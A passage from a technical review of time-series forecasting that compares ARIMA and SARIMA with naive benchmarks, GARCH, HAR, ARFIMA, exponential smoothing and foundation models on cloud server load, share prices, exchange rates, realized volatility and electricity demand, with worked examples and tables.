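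The error of the benchmark, the training mean, at one hour is 9.73 in the table above, 6.54 in the paper's text and 16.78 in the section on the LSTM. Using 6.54, SARIMA's error was 18% below the benchmark's at both one hour and three days. Using 9.73, its advantage was larger at one hour (45%) than at three days (18%). For the 14 clusters that Nashold and Krishnan list individually, the average advantage was 31% at one hour and 35% at three days. In all of these comparisons SARIMA beat the simple forecast at one hour, and it did badly there only against the LSTM.

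The mean is also an easy benchmark at one hour. High load will often still be high 20 minutes later, so the last observed value would be a harder test, but the paper has no one-hour figure for it alongside SARIMA's. The naive forecast that Nashold and Krishnan compared with the LSTM repeats the last *training* value throughout the test period. That value could be three days old, while the LSTM received fresh readings, so the LSTM's lead over the naive forecast is not very informative. At three days, the paper has no seasonal naive forecast, so we can't tell whether SARIMA did better than copying the previous day.

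SARIMA's set-up may have made it less accurate, especially at one hour. The non-seasonal terms matter most at that horizon, and Nashold and Krishnan chose them using hourly data, where one lag covers an hour rather than the 20 minutes it covers in the final model. They also gave all 50 clusters the same orders, although the clusters ranged from almost always idle to almost always busy. An automatic search on each cluster's own 20-minute data might have chosen more short lags.

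The paper's formula for the seasonal period, m = 24 × (s/60), where s is the number of minutes between observations, is probably a misprint. It correctly gives 24 for hourly data, but it gives 8 for 20-minute data, although a day has 72 such intervals. With m = 8, the model would look for a cycle of 2 hours and 40 minutes and would have no direct way to repeat a daily pattern. Nashold and Krishnan report that fitting slows down sharply as m increases and that they moved to hourly data to speed it up. This makes sense if m was 72 for the 20-minute data, but if it was 8, the move would have raised m to 24 and slowed fitting down. Their forecasts for the most regular clusters also follow the daily pattern closely.

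### Daily cycles, weekends and on/off loads

The differences between clusters are more convincing than the averages because some are too large to be due to the choice of test period. The three-day errors below are calculated from 216 values per cluster.

| Cluster | Pattern of use | SARIMA, three days | Benchmark, three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| WI | Strong daily cycle | 3.65 | 9.83 |
| MD | Daily cycle, with quiet weekends | 19.12 | 35.64 |
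| SD | Switches on and off | 67.75 | 50.09 |

On WI, the model cut the error by almost two thirds. Its seasonal terms tie the forecast for 9 a.m. to earlier readings at 9 a.m., so a forecast three days ahead is only three seasonal steps away. The error was higher than the 1.89 in the one-hour test, but it stayed far below the benchmark's at both horizons.

MD has the same kind of daily cycle on weekdays and very little use at weekends. A SARIMA model has one seasonal period, and Nashold and Krishnan set it to a day, so the model averaged the two kinds of day and its forecasts were too low for weekdays and too high for weekends. A weekly period would have needed m = 504, and the training data covered only twelve days, less than two full weeks. The model still nearly halved the benchmark's error. Electricity demand also has daily and weekly cycles, but forecasters have years of data for it.

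The SD cluster shows the opposite case. Suppose a cluster is at 0 half the time and at 100 the other half. A constant forecast of 50 always misses by 50, and a random guess between 0 and 100 misses by 50 on average. SARIMA missed SD by 67.75, worse than either. According to Nashold and Krishnan, it fitted a rising trend to the switching and tried to fit patterns that were not there. They found similar failures on other on/off clusters (VA and MO) and on one with erratic bursts (AL). In a preliminary run on hourly data, SARIMA beat the mean on 68% of the clusters.

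Nashold and Krishnan report that the LSTM could easily handle the sudden drop in SD's load, and they credit its weaker assumptions about the data. The sliding window explains the result at least as well. After the drop, the LSTM's inputs included the new load, while SARIMA was still working from data up to three days old. An ARIMA model that received each new reading would also adjust after such a change, because its autoregressive term carries the latest level forward. Neither model's inputs show when somebody will next start or stop a large job, so both will miss the change itself, whether they forecast 20 minutes or three days ahead.

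### Later tests on server data

More recent studies include automatic ARIMA models, usually as a baseline for time-series foundation models. The closest in design is by Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026), in *CLOUDADV*, who forecast CPU and memory use on seven virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a cloud provider's hardware) with 196 days of data. They moved the forecast origin forward one step at a time for ARIMA and for the foundation models. These are their average results for CPU use:

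| Planning scale | Step | ARIMA, MASE | Seasonal naive, MASE | Chronos-2 (foundation model), MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 30 minutes | 1.84 | 1.75 | 0.92 |
| Week | 6 hours | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Month | 12 hours | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

ARIMA's error is twice the foundation model's at the day scale and less than one and a half times at the month scale, but this may not mean that ARIMA improves at longer horizons. Bell and colleagues give the forecast lengths for one of their other models as 48, 4 and 2 steps, each of which comes to 24 hours. If the same lengths apply to ARIMA, all three rows are forecasts about one day ahead, and the lower rows are easier because averaging over 6 or 12 hours smooths out the bursts. The table would then contain no evidence about longer horizons.

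ARIMA had a higher MASE than the seasonal naive forecast at every scale, even though ARIMA kept receiving new data while Bell and colleagues made the seasonal naive forecast only once, for the whole test period of about 39 days. ARIMA had the lower RMSE at every scale, for example 6.40 against 7.27 at the day scale, possibly because it did better on the one busy machine, which weighs heavily in an error measured in raw units. The other six machines averaged about 10% CPU use or less.

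This comparison is limited because Bell and colleagues fitted ARIMA to only the latest 200 observations, about four days at the 30-minute step, and because seven machines is a small sample. For memory, ARIMA had the lowest MASE of the six methods at the day scale (5.07, against 20.62 for the seasonal naive forecast) and the week scale (3.62, against 6.75). Memory use can shift to a new level when an application changes, and a forecast that starts from the current level has a large advantage over one made weeks earlier.

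*This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. Its benchmark, BOOM, has 2,807 series of measurements from the internal systems of Datadog, a monitoring company, such as CPU use, request rates and error counts. These series have more spikes, longer flat stretches and less regular cycles than those in general forecasting benchmarks. AutoARIMA's error was 18% below that of the seasonal naive forecast, while the error of Datadog's own foundation model, Toto, was 38% below it. AutoARIMA also beat two of the other foundation models and, slightly, automatic exponential smoothing. It was therefore worth using on irregular server data, but it was no longer close to the best model available. *Toto 2.0* (2026) has since widened the gap with a model that scores better on BOOM than the original Toto and has about a seventh of its parameters.

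The comparison favours Toto. Datadog trained it partly on its own production data, and the benchmark comes from a separate test environment at the same company. AutoARIMA could also use at most 1,000 past values, which is under 17 hours of one-minute data, so its input never covered a full day. The foundation models received 2,048 values, or about 34 hours.

Cohen and colleagues report results by horizon for the foundation models but not for AutoARIMA. Toto's error was 54% of the seasonal naive error at short horizons (mostly 48 or 60 steps) and 69% at horizons fifteen times as long. The other leading foundation models' errors also rose relative to the seasonal naive error. On this data, recent observations become less useful at longer horizons, even for models that can learn complicated patterns, and the seasonal naive forecast becomes harder to beat.

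*GIFT-Eval* (2024), a benchmark that covers seven fields including web and cloud data, reports AutoARIMA results by horizon. Relative to the seasonal naive forecast, AutoARIMA's MAPE was 0.92 at short horizons, 0.99 at medium ones and 1.04 at long ones. This is the reverse of being weak at short horizons and strong at long ones, but the evidence is poor. Only about 3,900 of the 144,000 series have medium and long tests, so the three averages describe different data. AutoARIMA's scores also exactly equal the seasonal naive scores on the 10-second server data and much of the 15-minute data, which would almost never happen with a fitted model. Most likely, AutoARIMA failed or ran too slowly and the seasonal naive forecast replaced it, which would pull its averages towards 1 wherever such series are common. On web and cloud data as a whole, AutoARIMA's MAPE was 0.89, against 0.60 for PatchTST,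 a neural network trained on that data.

Other studies support the contrast between WI and SD more directly than they support any rule about horizons. *Taming Cold Starts* (2025) compares ARIMA with a forecast built from regular cycles for predicting the rate of requests to small programs that a cloud provider starts on demand. On real request records from Azure, ARIMA was 82.5% accurate and the cycle-based forecast 86.2%. On synthetic requests, they were 95.9% and 95.3% accurate. ARIMA's accuracy differed by 13 points between the two datasets, while the two methods differed by less than four points on either one. In *CloudCons* (2026), foundation models had a clear lead on bursty Azure data, but a narrower one on records from Google's Borg system, where seasonality is strong and the workloads resemble one another. PatchTST was the model that nearly caught up on the Borg data, so the result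 is better evidence about regular cycles than about ARIMA.

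## Share prices and exchange rates: when no change is the best forecast

Unlike server load, share prices and exchange rates don't follow the working day, and traders tend to remove any other pattern they find. If past prices showed that a share would rise tomorrow, traders would buy it today and push the price up at once. According to the efficient-markets hypothesis, prices already reflect public information, so the next move depends mostly on future news. The hypothesis is probably not exactly true, but even if it is only nearly true, past prices contain very little that ARIMA can use.

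### From prices to a random walk

An analyst who fits ARIMA to a share price normally takes logarithms and differences once, which turns the prices into daily returns. Whether to add AR or MA terms then depends on how well one day's return predicts the next. Suppose returns have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.05. Over n days, one AR term lowers the fit part of Akaike's criterion by about n × 0.05², but the extra coefficient adds a penalty of 2. With fewer than about 800 days of data, the software therefore leaves the term out and selects ARIMA(0,1,0), the random walk.

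Keeping the autoregressive term, with its coefficient of 0.05, barely improves the forecast. The model then explains 0.05², or 0.25%, of the variance of returns, and the standard error of its one-day forecast falls from 1% to about 0.999%. After a 2% rise today, it forecasts a rise of 0.1% tomorrow and 0.005% the day after, and the forecast price levels off about 0.105% above today's. Even this gain assumes that the analyst knows the coefficient. Estimating it from n days of data raises the error variance by a fraction of about 1/n, so with 400 days the estimation error cancels the gain.

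The AR term helps even less at longer horizons. The error of the no-change forecast grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, to about 4.6% at 21 trading days (a month) and 16% at 252 (a year). The small autocorrelation raises the errors to about 1.05 times these figures, but the AR term still shifts the price forecast by only a twentieth of today's move. The share of the variance it explains therefore drops from 0.25% at one day to about 0.01% at 21 days and 0.001% at 252.

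Average growth is the one component that matters more as the forecast horizon lengthens. If a share index rises by 7% a year on average, a one-year forecast that ignores this growth has a typical error of 17.3%, compared with 15.9% for a forecast that includes the true rate. The analyst has to estimate the rate, though, and an estimate from four years of data has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Using that estimate raises the typical error to 17.7%, slightly worse than ignoring growth. With twenty years of data, the error falls to 16.3%, provided that the average growth rate has not changed.

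### Why the chart looks so good

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a forecast line can look accurate when it only trails the real series by one step, and daily prices are a prime example. Suppose the log price has a standard deviation of 10% around its average over the test period. A no-change forecast that misses by 1% a day explains 1 − (1/10)², or 99%, of the variance of the price level. It explains none of the variance of the daily changes, since it always forecasts a change of zero. The quickest check is to subtract the previous day's price from both the forecast and the outcome and plot the differences.

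*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) compares regressions and neural networks with a no-change forecast, which repeats today's close. The task is to forecast the closing level of the S&P 500 share index one day ahead, with data from January 2006 to July 2025. Sitaula and Opitz name three practices that make the errors published in S&P 500 research look small. Some studies omit the no-change benchmark. Others smooth the test prices before scoring, so the error measures the fit to the smoothed series instead of the actual prices. Others train the same network many times and report only the best run. According to Sitaula and Opitz, the three practices together can make a model that is no better than the no-change forecast appear 30 to 40% more accurate.

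Testing on returns avoids the problem, because knowing yesterday's price doesn't make a return forecast look accurate. Berger (2025), in *Deep Learning and Econometric Time Series Analysis*, forecast simulated and real daily returns one day ahead. Each model was trained on 1,024 days and then forecast the next 256. The benchmark was ARMA, which is ARIMA without differencing, with up to five autoregressive and five moving-average lags. Across more than 512,000 in-sample and out-of-sample forecasts, Berger found that single-layer recurrent neural networks were a solid alternative to ARMA.

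This shows little about how far either method improves on a forecast of zero, and autocorrelations of the size above leave very little room for improvement. Berger also cites an experiment by Siami-Namini and colleagues in which an LSTM cut the in-sample error on monthly index returns by up to 80% compared with ARMA. An 80% cut would require the network to explain 96% of the variance that ARMA left unexplained, and a result like that on new data would be a reason to look for a mistake.

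### Exchange rates from one month to several years

The best-known test of the random walk at several horizons is Meese and Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), which used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. They fitted each model to data up to November 1976, forecast 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, then added a month of data and repeated the process. The models included six univariate methods, mostly autoregressions with different rules for choosing and weighting the lags, and three economic models built on money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade balances. Meese and Rogoff gave the economic models the actual future values of these variables, which a real forecaster would not have.

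The table shows root mean squared errors, roughly in percent. The fifth column is the one-month error multiplied by √12, following the square-root rule. The last column is the error of the best of the three economic models, in the versions that use price levels instead of money supplies.

| Dollar against | No change, 1 month | No change, 6 months | No change, 12 months | Square-root rule, 12 months | Best economic model, 12 months |
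|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German mark | 3.17 | 8.71 | 12.98 | 10.98 | 15.25 |
| Japanese yen | 3.70 | 11.58 | 18.31 | 12.82 | 20.55 |
| British pound | 2.56 | 6.45 | 9.96 | 8.87 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted basket | 1.99 | 6.09 | 8.65 | 6.89 | 9.45 |

At twelve months, the no-change errors were 12 to 43% larger than the square-root rule predicts, so the rates probably moved in one direction for long stretches. An ARIMA-type model should be able to exploit such runs if they follow a stable pattern, but the univariate methods mostly failed to. None of them beat the random walk for the mark at any horizon. Adding a constant drift helped slightly for the pound at six and twelve months but made forecasts much worse for the yen and the basket. Meese and Rogoff reported the largest gain, 1.5% at six months and 4.8% at twelve, from an autoregression on detrended yen data. With so many combinations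 of method, currency and horizon, chance alone would produce a few wins. The test period also lasted less than five years, so it contains only four full twelve-month forecasts that do not overlap.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result for horizons up to a year. In a follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), Meese and Rogoff found that the economic models did somewhat less badly on data from 1980 to 1984, though only the dollar/yen result came near statistical significance. In his *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"* (2008), Rogoff still considered the random walk very hard to beat between one month and one year. The main exceptions were horizons beyond two years and the currencies of commodity exporters such as Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which move with the world prices of their exports. The paper he was commenting on, by Engel, Mark and West, reports better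 forecasts at long horizons and from pooling many countries.

Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published forecast errors and divided each by the error of the random walk, which forecasts no change. The mean ratio was 1.042, so the models' errors were on average about 4% larger than the random walk's. The ratio fell by roughly 0.2% for each extra month of horizon, and at that rate the average model would match the random walk at about three years. Models based on purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates move to equalise prices between countries, had errors about 7% lower than models based on money supplies. Studies in the top journals reported errors about 3% lower than the rest. Jackson and Magkonis interpret this as publication bias, so the true ratios may be higher.

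Newer evidence also favours the economic models. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, find that a standard model fits the dollar well in the 21st century, after fitting poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and they credit better monetary policy. Their finding concerns explaining past movements, not forecasting new ones. Even where economic models do forecast better, the improvement comes mainly from price levels and data on other countries. ARIMA uses only the exchange rate's own past, so it gains no similar advantage at longer horizons.

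### Forecasting the size of the next move

The direction of the next return is close to unpredictable, but its size is easier to predict, because large moves in either direction tend to follow large moves, and quiet days tend to follow quiet days. ARIMA assumes constant variance, so it gives the same one-day interval in a crisis as in a calm period. If the model estimates a standard deviation of 1%, its 95% interval is ±1.96%. That interval contains only about 67% of returns in a week when the true standard deviation is 2%, and 99.9% in a week when it is 0.6%. Over several years these errors partly offset each other, so average coverage can look acceptable even though the intervals are too narrow in volatile weeks, when people need them most.

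GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) lets the variance change from day to day. Its most common form, GARCH(1,1), is

σ²ₜ = ω + α ε²ₜ₋₁ + β σ²ₜ₋₁

where σ²ₜ is the variance the model expects for day t, εₜ₋₁ is yesterday's innovation, and ω, α and β are coefficients. If α + β is below 1, the variance returns to a long-run average of ω/(1 − α − β). With ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90, in squared percentage points, the average variance is 1. After a 4% fall on a day when the model expected the average variance, the next day's variance is 0.02 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.2, a standard deviation of about 1.5%.

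The excess variance is then multiplied by α + β, here 0.98, each day, so half of it is gone after about 34 trading days. Forecasts from an AR(1) model decay towards the mean in the same way, and GARCH(1,1) implies that squared innovations follow an ARMA(1,1) process. The price forecast does not change, but its standard error rises from 1.0% to 1.5% for the next day, from 4.6% to 6.5% over 21 days and from 15.9% to 17.7% over 252 days. For an investor planning a year ahead, last week's crash adds little to the usual uncertainty.

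GARCH infers the variance from daily returns, but data on trades within the day allow a more direct measurement. Realized variance is the sum of a day's squared five-minute returns, and realized volatility is its square root. The heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Corsi proposed in 2009, predicts tomorrow's realized volatility from today's value and the averages over the last week and month:

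σ̂ₜ₊₁ = β₀ + β₁σₜ + β₂σ̄ₜ(5) + β₃σ̄ₜ(22)

Here σₜ is today's realized volatility, and σ̄ₜ(5) and σ̄ₜ(22) are its averages over the last 5 and 22 trading days. If β₀ = 0.1, β₁ = β₂ = 0.35 and β₃ = 0.2, and volatility was 2% today and averaged 1.5% over the last 5 days and 1% over the last 22, the forecast is 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.525 + 0.2, or about 1.5%. HAR is an autoregression with 22 lags but only four coefficients. With these coefficients, today's volatility gets a weight of 0.43, each of the previous four days about 0.08 and each of the 17 days before that about 0.01. Log-HAR applies the same equation to logarithms, which keeps the forecasts positive and reduces the influence of extreme days.

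### Long memory

The monthly average is useful in HAR because volatility takes a long time to settle. In an AR(1) model, autocorrelations shrink by a constant factor with each lag and soon vanish. In a long-memory series they shrink ever more slowly. ARFIMA, the F standing for "fractionally", describes this by allowing the number of differences d to be a fraction:

φ(B) (1 − B)ᵈ (yₜ − μ) = θ(B) εₜ

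A fractional difference subtracts a fraction of every past value from the current one. With d = 0.4, a typical value for realized volatility, it subtracts 0.4 of the previous day's deviation from the mean, 0.12 of the one before, and 0.064 of the one before that. The weights fade slowly but never reach zero. For d between 0 and 0.5, the series is stationary and returns to its mean.

If d is 0.4 and there are no AR or MA terms, the autocorrelation is 0.67 at a lag of one day, 0.36 at 22 days and 0.22 at 252 days. In an AR(1) model with the same one-day autocorrelation, it would be close to zero at 22 days. A short-memory model therefore tends to forecast a return to normal too soon. Vera-Valdés (2020), in *On Long Memory Origins and Forecast Horizons*, illustrates this with Hurst's work on Nile reservoirs. A dam built on short-memory forecasts would be more likely to overflow, because high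 water lasts longer than those forecasts predict.

In practice ARFIMA improves only modestly on ARMA. Vera-Valdés simulated series with d = 0.3, fitted each model to 1,000 values and forecast up to 300 steps ahead. ARFIMA had the lowest average error at every horizon, but ARMA(1,1) was about 2% worse in mean absolute error over the first five steps and 1% worse over 300. An ARMA model with two well-chosen coefficients can approximate long memory over many steps. Repeating the last value was about 23% worse than ARFIMA over five steps and 43% worse over 300. For real data on the variance of the S&P 500, ARMA forecast best up to a month ahead and ARFIMA beyond that.

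The no-change forecast also shows why one test on one series can mislead. It had the worst average error over the first five steps, yet it was among the statistically best models in 21% of the simulated series, more often than any competitor. Sometimes a series happens to stay near its last value for a few steps, which makes the no-change forecast more accurate than more complex models.

### Volatility forecasts at 1, 5 and 22 days

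*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine foundation models with eight econometric ones on 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. Brini refitted the econometric models every day on the latest 1,000 days of data. The foundation models received up to 1,000 past values and no further training. Each model forecast volatility on a single day 1, 5 or 22 trading days ahead.

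Brini scored the forecasts with QLIKE, a loss equal to x − log x − 1, where x is the realized variance divided by the forecast variance. A perfect forecast scores 0. Forecasting half the true variance scores 0.31 and forecasting double scores 0.19, so QLIKE penalizes underestimating risk more than overestimating it. The table gives each model's loss divided by that of Log-HAR, averaged over the 50 assets, so a figure below 1 means the model did better than Log-HAR.

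| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| ARMA on log volatility | 1.006 | 1.051 | 1.133 |
| ARFIMA on log volatility | 1.016 | 1.060 | 1.104 |
| Tiny Time Mixers (foundation model) | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (foundation model) | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial (foundation model) | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Toto (foundation model) | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |

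ARMA was almost as good as Log-HAR for the next day and 13% worse a month ahead. ARFIMA was slightly less accurate than ARMA at one and five days but more accurate at 22, which fits the S&P 500 result from Vera-Valdés. Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest of the foundation models, with under a million parameters, was the only one to beat Log-HAR at every horizon. Toto, which did well on server data from the company that built it, was less accurate than Log-HAR at all three. Brini tested the original Toto and an older version of Chronos, so the table does not cover the newest foundation models.

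Part of Tiny Time Mixers' small lead comes from the level of its forecasts. All the models forecast too low a variance on average, and QLIKE penalises that heavily. When Brini adjusted every model's level, the lead disappeared at one and five days but remained at 22 days. The pretraining data could also have overlapped with the test period, but Brini found no sign that the foundation models did significantly worse after their weights were last changed.

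All the forecasts deteriorate quickly as the horizon lengthens, which the ratios don't show. In a regression of actual volatility on the forecasts, Log-HAR explained 52% of the variance one day ahead, 29% at five days and 6% at 22. ARFIMA explained 51%, 27% and 6.5%. In theory, forecasts could explain at most 52%, 36% and 26% of the variance in a pure long-memory series with d = 0.4, and 52%, 4% and practically nothing in an AR(1) series with the same one-day accuracy. Real volatility lies between the two, probably because shocks such as the one in March 2020 can't be predicted from earlier data.

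The differences between good models are worth little to investors. Brini calculated the benefit to an investor who adjusts a holding daily to keep its risk constant. Before trading costs, switching from Log-HAR to Tiny Time Mixers added about 0.02% of wealth a year at horizons of one and five days and no significant amount at 22 days. A perfect forecast of the next day's variance would have added 0.46%. After trading costs, the gain from Tiny Time Mixers at one day rose to about 0.2%, mainly because its forecasts changed less from day to day and so required fewer trades.

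## Electricity demand: several seasonal cycles at once

Past electricity demand is a good guide to tomorrow's demand because people wake, work, cook and sleep at much the same times each day. Grid operators rely on this when they forecast demand from minutes to a day ahead and decide which power stations to run. Demand is difficult for ARIMA because it follows several cycles at once. In half-hourly data, the daily cycle is 48 steps long, the weekly cycle 336 and the yearly cycle about 17,520.

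A standard SARIMA model allows only one seasonal period. With a daily period, it averages weekdays and weekends together, as it did on one of the clusters in the cloud study. *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles*, a textbook chapter, attributes this limit to the age of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which statisticians developed when most series were monthly or quarterly.

### The cost of a long season

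A seasonal period of 336 steps covers both the daily and weekly cycles, because each week contains seven daily cycles. The model can then compare Tuesday at 9:00 with the previous Tuesday at 9:00, but it takes longer to fit. Software usually fits SARIMA models with a Kalman filter, which steps through the data while keeping a list of numbers called the state. The state summarises all the past values and errors the model still needs. At every step, the filter also updates a square table of the uncertainties in the state. For SARIMA(1,0,1)(1,0,1)m in its standard form, the state has m + 2 entries.

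| Seasonal cycle | m | Entries in the state | Entries in the square table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year, monthly data | 12 | 14 | 196 |
| Day, half-hourly data | 48 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Week, half-hourly data | 336 | 338 | 114,244 |
| Year, half-hourly data | 17,520 | 17,522 | 307 million |

The last table would take about 2.5 gigabytes of memory, and the software would have to run through the whole series again for every set of coefficients it tried. *ssarima()*, the guide to an R function for seasonal ARIMA models, warns that models with several seasons are "very slow in estimation" and "very capricious". A later function, *msarima*, leaves out lags with zero coefficients. This shortens the state considerably, since the model in the table has non-zero coefficients only at lags 1, m and m + 1.

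Even with faster software, long seasonal cycles leave little data for fitting. Twenty weeks of half-hourly demand contain 6,720 observations but only 20 readings for Tuesday at 9:00. A yearly seasonal difference uses up the whole first year, so only one year of a two-year series remains for fitting.

Some analysts avoid the long season by aggregating the data, which can remove the pattern they set out to forecast. *Electricity Demand Prediction Using SARIMA*, by Iatsyshyn, Uzel and colleagues, describes its model as capturing daily and weekly cycles in 48,046 hourly readings from Panama. However, the fitted model is a (3,0,1) with no seasonal terms, and it uses only 218 observations from January 2015 to March 2019, or one a week. Its innovation variance is also consistent with weekly totals, which contain no daily or weekly cycle. The reported root mean squared error is 173 MW, against a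 standard deviation of 192 MW for hourly demand, so the forecasts are little better than always predicting the average. Over the longer test period, they stay near 1,200 MW while actual demand moves between 800 and 1,600 MW. Because the model has no seasonal terms, these results are not evidence of how a seasonal model would perform.

### Two seasonal factors in one model

Double seasonal ARIMA adds another set of seasonal terms to the equation:

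φ(B) Φ(Bᵐ¹) Ω(Bᵐ²) (1 − B)ᵈ (1 − Bᵐ¹)ᴰ¹ (1 − Bᵐ²)ᴰ² (yₜ − c) = θ(B) Θ(Bᵐ¹) Ψ(Bᵐ²) εₜ

Here m1 is the daily period and m2 is the weekly period, which are 48 and 336 for half-hourly data. Φ and Θ contain the daily coefficients, and Ω and Ψ contain the weekly ones.

Multiplying the factors shows which past values the model uses. With one difference of each kind and no other terms, the forecast for the next half-hour is

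yₜ₋₁ + (yₜ₋₄₈ − yₜ₋₄₉) + (yₜ₋₃₃₆ − yₜ₋₃₃₇) − (yₜ₋₃₈₄ − yₜ₋₃₈₅)

Suppose it is Tuesday at 8:30 and demand is 38,000 MW. Between 8:30 and 9:00, demand rose by 1,000 MW yesterday, by 1,200 MW last Tuesday and by 1,100 MW on Monday of last week. The forecast for 9:00 adds yesterday's rise to current demand and adjusts for last week's difference between Tuesday and Monday, which gives 38,000 + 1,000 + (1,200 − 1,100) = 39,100 MW.

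Full differencing is rarely the best choice for demand. Taylor, de Menezes and McSharry (2006), in *A comparison of univariate methods for forecasting electricity demand*, fitted double seasonal models to hourly demand in Rio de Janeiro and half-hourly demand in England and Wales. Both series fitted best without any differencing. For England and Wales they chose orders (2,0,1)(2,0,1)48(1,0,2)336:

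(1 − 1.40B + 0.42B²)(1 − 1.04B⁴⁸ + 0.09B⁹⁶)(1 − 0.97B³³⁶)(yₜ − 26,441) = (1 − 0.20B)(1 − 0.68B⁴⁸)(1 − 0.61B³³⁶ − 0.09B⁶⁷²) εₜ

The weekly coefficient of 0.97 is close to a full weekly difference, but the model still returns to its mean of 26,441 MW, though very slowly. The Rio model needed more terms, with lags of up to three days in the daily part and three weeks in the weekly part.

### Errors from one minute to one day ahead

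The main rival to double seasonal ARIMA is an extension of Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, which updates a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern with each new observation. Taylor (2003), in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting Using Double Seasonal Exponential Smoothing*, gave it separate daily and weekly patterns. The extended method also carries forward part of the latest error, so if demand is now above its usual pattern by e, the forecast k steps ahead adds φᵏe. On half-hourly demand, with lead times from half an hour to a day, this method was more accurate than double seasonal ARIMA.

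Taylor and colleagues repeated the comparison on their two series, each 30 weeks long. After smoothing out the public holidays, they fitted every method to the first 20 weeks, kept the coefficients fixed, and forecast up to 24 hours ahead over the last ten. In England and Wales, double seasonal exponential smoothing was more accurate than ARIMA at every lead time. Only a regression on the main patterns in the daily demand curve was more accurate still, and only between 6 and 16 hours ahead. Exponential smoothing also did particularly well in Rio, where the clocks went forward two weeks into the test and slightly altered the daily pattern.

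Their charts show how the ranking of methods changes with lead time. The growth of ARIMA's error can be calculated from the England and Wales equation by summing squared weights, as for the airline model. The coefficients are rounded, so the ratios are approximate. The last column uses the φ of 0.98 that Taylor and colleagues estimated for exponential smoothing on the same data.

| Lead time | ARIMA error relative to half an hour ahead | Share of the current deviation that exponential smoothing carries forward |
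|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.0 | 98% |
| 1 hour | 1.6 | 96% |
| 6 hours | 3.9 | 78% |
| 12 hours | 4.8 | 62% |
| 24 hours | 5.2 | 38% |

Most of the growth in forecast error comes in the first six hours, as the latest readings become less useful. After that, the forecast relies mainly on the daily and weekly patterns, which are almost as reliable a day ahead as half a day ahead.

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the demand from the same time last week. It does not use the latest readings, so its error is about the same at every lead time up to a week. ARIMA's advantage over it must therefore be largest for the next half-hour and shrink from there, though ARIMA was still more accurate on both series at 24 hours. This pattern agrees with the textbook advice and is the opposite of the rule that SARIMA is weak at short horizons and strong at longer ones.

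The seasonal naive forecast improved greatly with a simple correction for its own recent errors, and it then beat a neural network in Rio. In England and Wales the network was competitive up to about five hours ahead and then fell behind. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the network may have fallen behind because it reused its own forecasts as inputs, which can magnify errors in a non-linear model.

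Taylor and McSharry (2007), in *Short-term Load Forecasting Methods*, ran a similar comparison of forecasts up to a day ahead, using demand from ten European countries. The ranking of methods was similar across all ten, with double seasonal exponential smoothing the most accurate. Taylor devised that method and helped run all of these tests, but the agreement across countries makes it unlikely that the result comes from a lucky choice of data.

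*An Evaluation of Methods for Very Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Taylor, 2008) covers the shortest lead times. It uses 30 weeks of minute-by-minute demand in Great Britain, so a day has 1,440 steps and a week has 10,080. The ARIMA model needed 31 parameters, with weekly lags reaching back five weeks, and differencing made its forecasts worse. It was about as accurate as Holt-Winters smoothing with only a weekly cycle, and less accurate than the double seasonal version, at lead times from one to 30 minutes. The seasonal naive forecast had errors of about 2% at all these lead times, while the better models had errors well under 1%.

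The daily cycle matters even for forecasts ten minutes ahead, although it is 1,440 steps long. The no-change forecast and the other non-seasonal methods were poor beyond a couple of minutes, probably because demand can climb steeply in the morning and only a seasonal model forecasts the climb.

Taylor also found that choosing the exponential smoothing parameters to minimise errors 30 minutes ahead, instead of the usual one minute, improved the forecasts at every lead time beyond the first minute. The weight on new information about the daily pattern rose from 0.03 to 0.27. The ARIMA model was fitted by maximum likelihood, which in effect minimises one-minute errors, so part of its disadvantage may come from the fitting criterion and not from the model.

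### When weather forecasts become more useful than past demand

Weather changes demand through heating, cooling and lighting. A model based only on past demand reflects a cold spell only after people have turned their heating on. Suppose demand rises by 300 MW for each degree the temperature falls, and tomorrow will be four degrees colder than today. A model without temperature data misses the 1,200 MW rise, while a model using a temperature forecast that is one degree out is off by 300 MW.

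The usual way to add weather to ARIMA is a regression with ARIMA errors:

yₜ = a + βxₜ + nₜ

where xₜ is temperature or another weather variable, β is its effect on demand, and nₜ follows an ARIMA model. At a lead time of 24 hours, the forecaster needs tomorrow's x, so errors in the weather forecast pass into the demand forecast. Tests that use the actual temperature instead, as Meese and Rogoff did with the inputs to their exchange-rate models, make the method look better than it would be in use.

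In the minute-by-minute study, Taylor compared double seasonal exponential smoothing with the method that National Grid, the British transmission company, used at the time. National Grid's method used weather to forecast demand at 10 or 11 points on the daily curve, such as the evening peak, and filled in the minutes between them from the shape of an earlier day. This method was uncompetitive up to 30 minutes ahead but more accurate than exponential smoothing beyond about four hours. A simple average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either one beyond about an hour.

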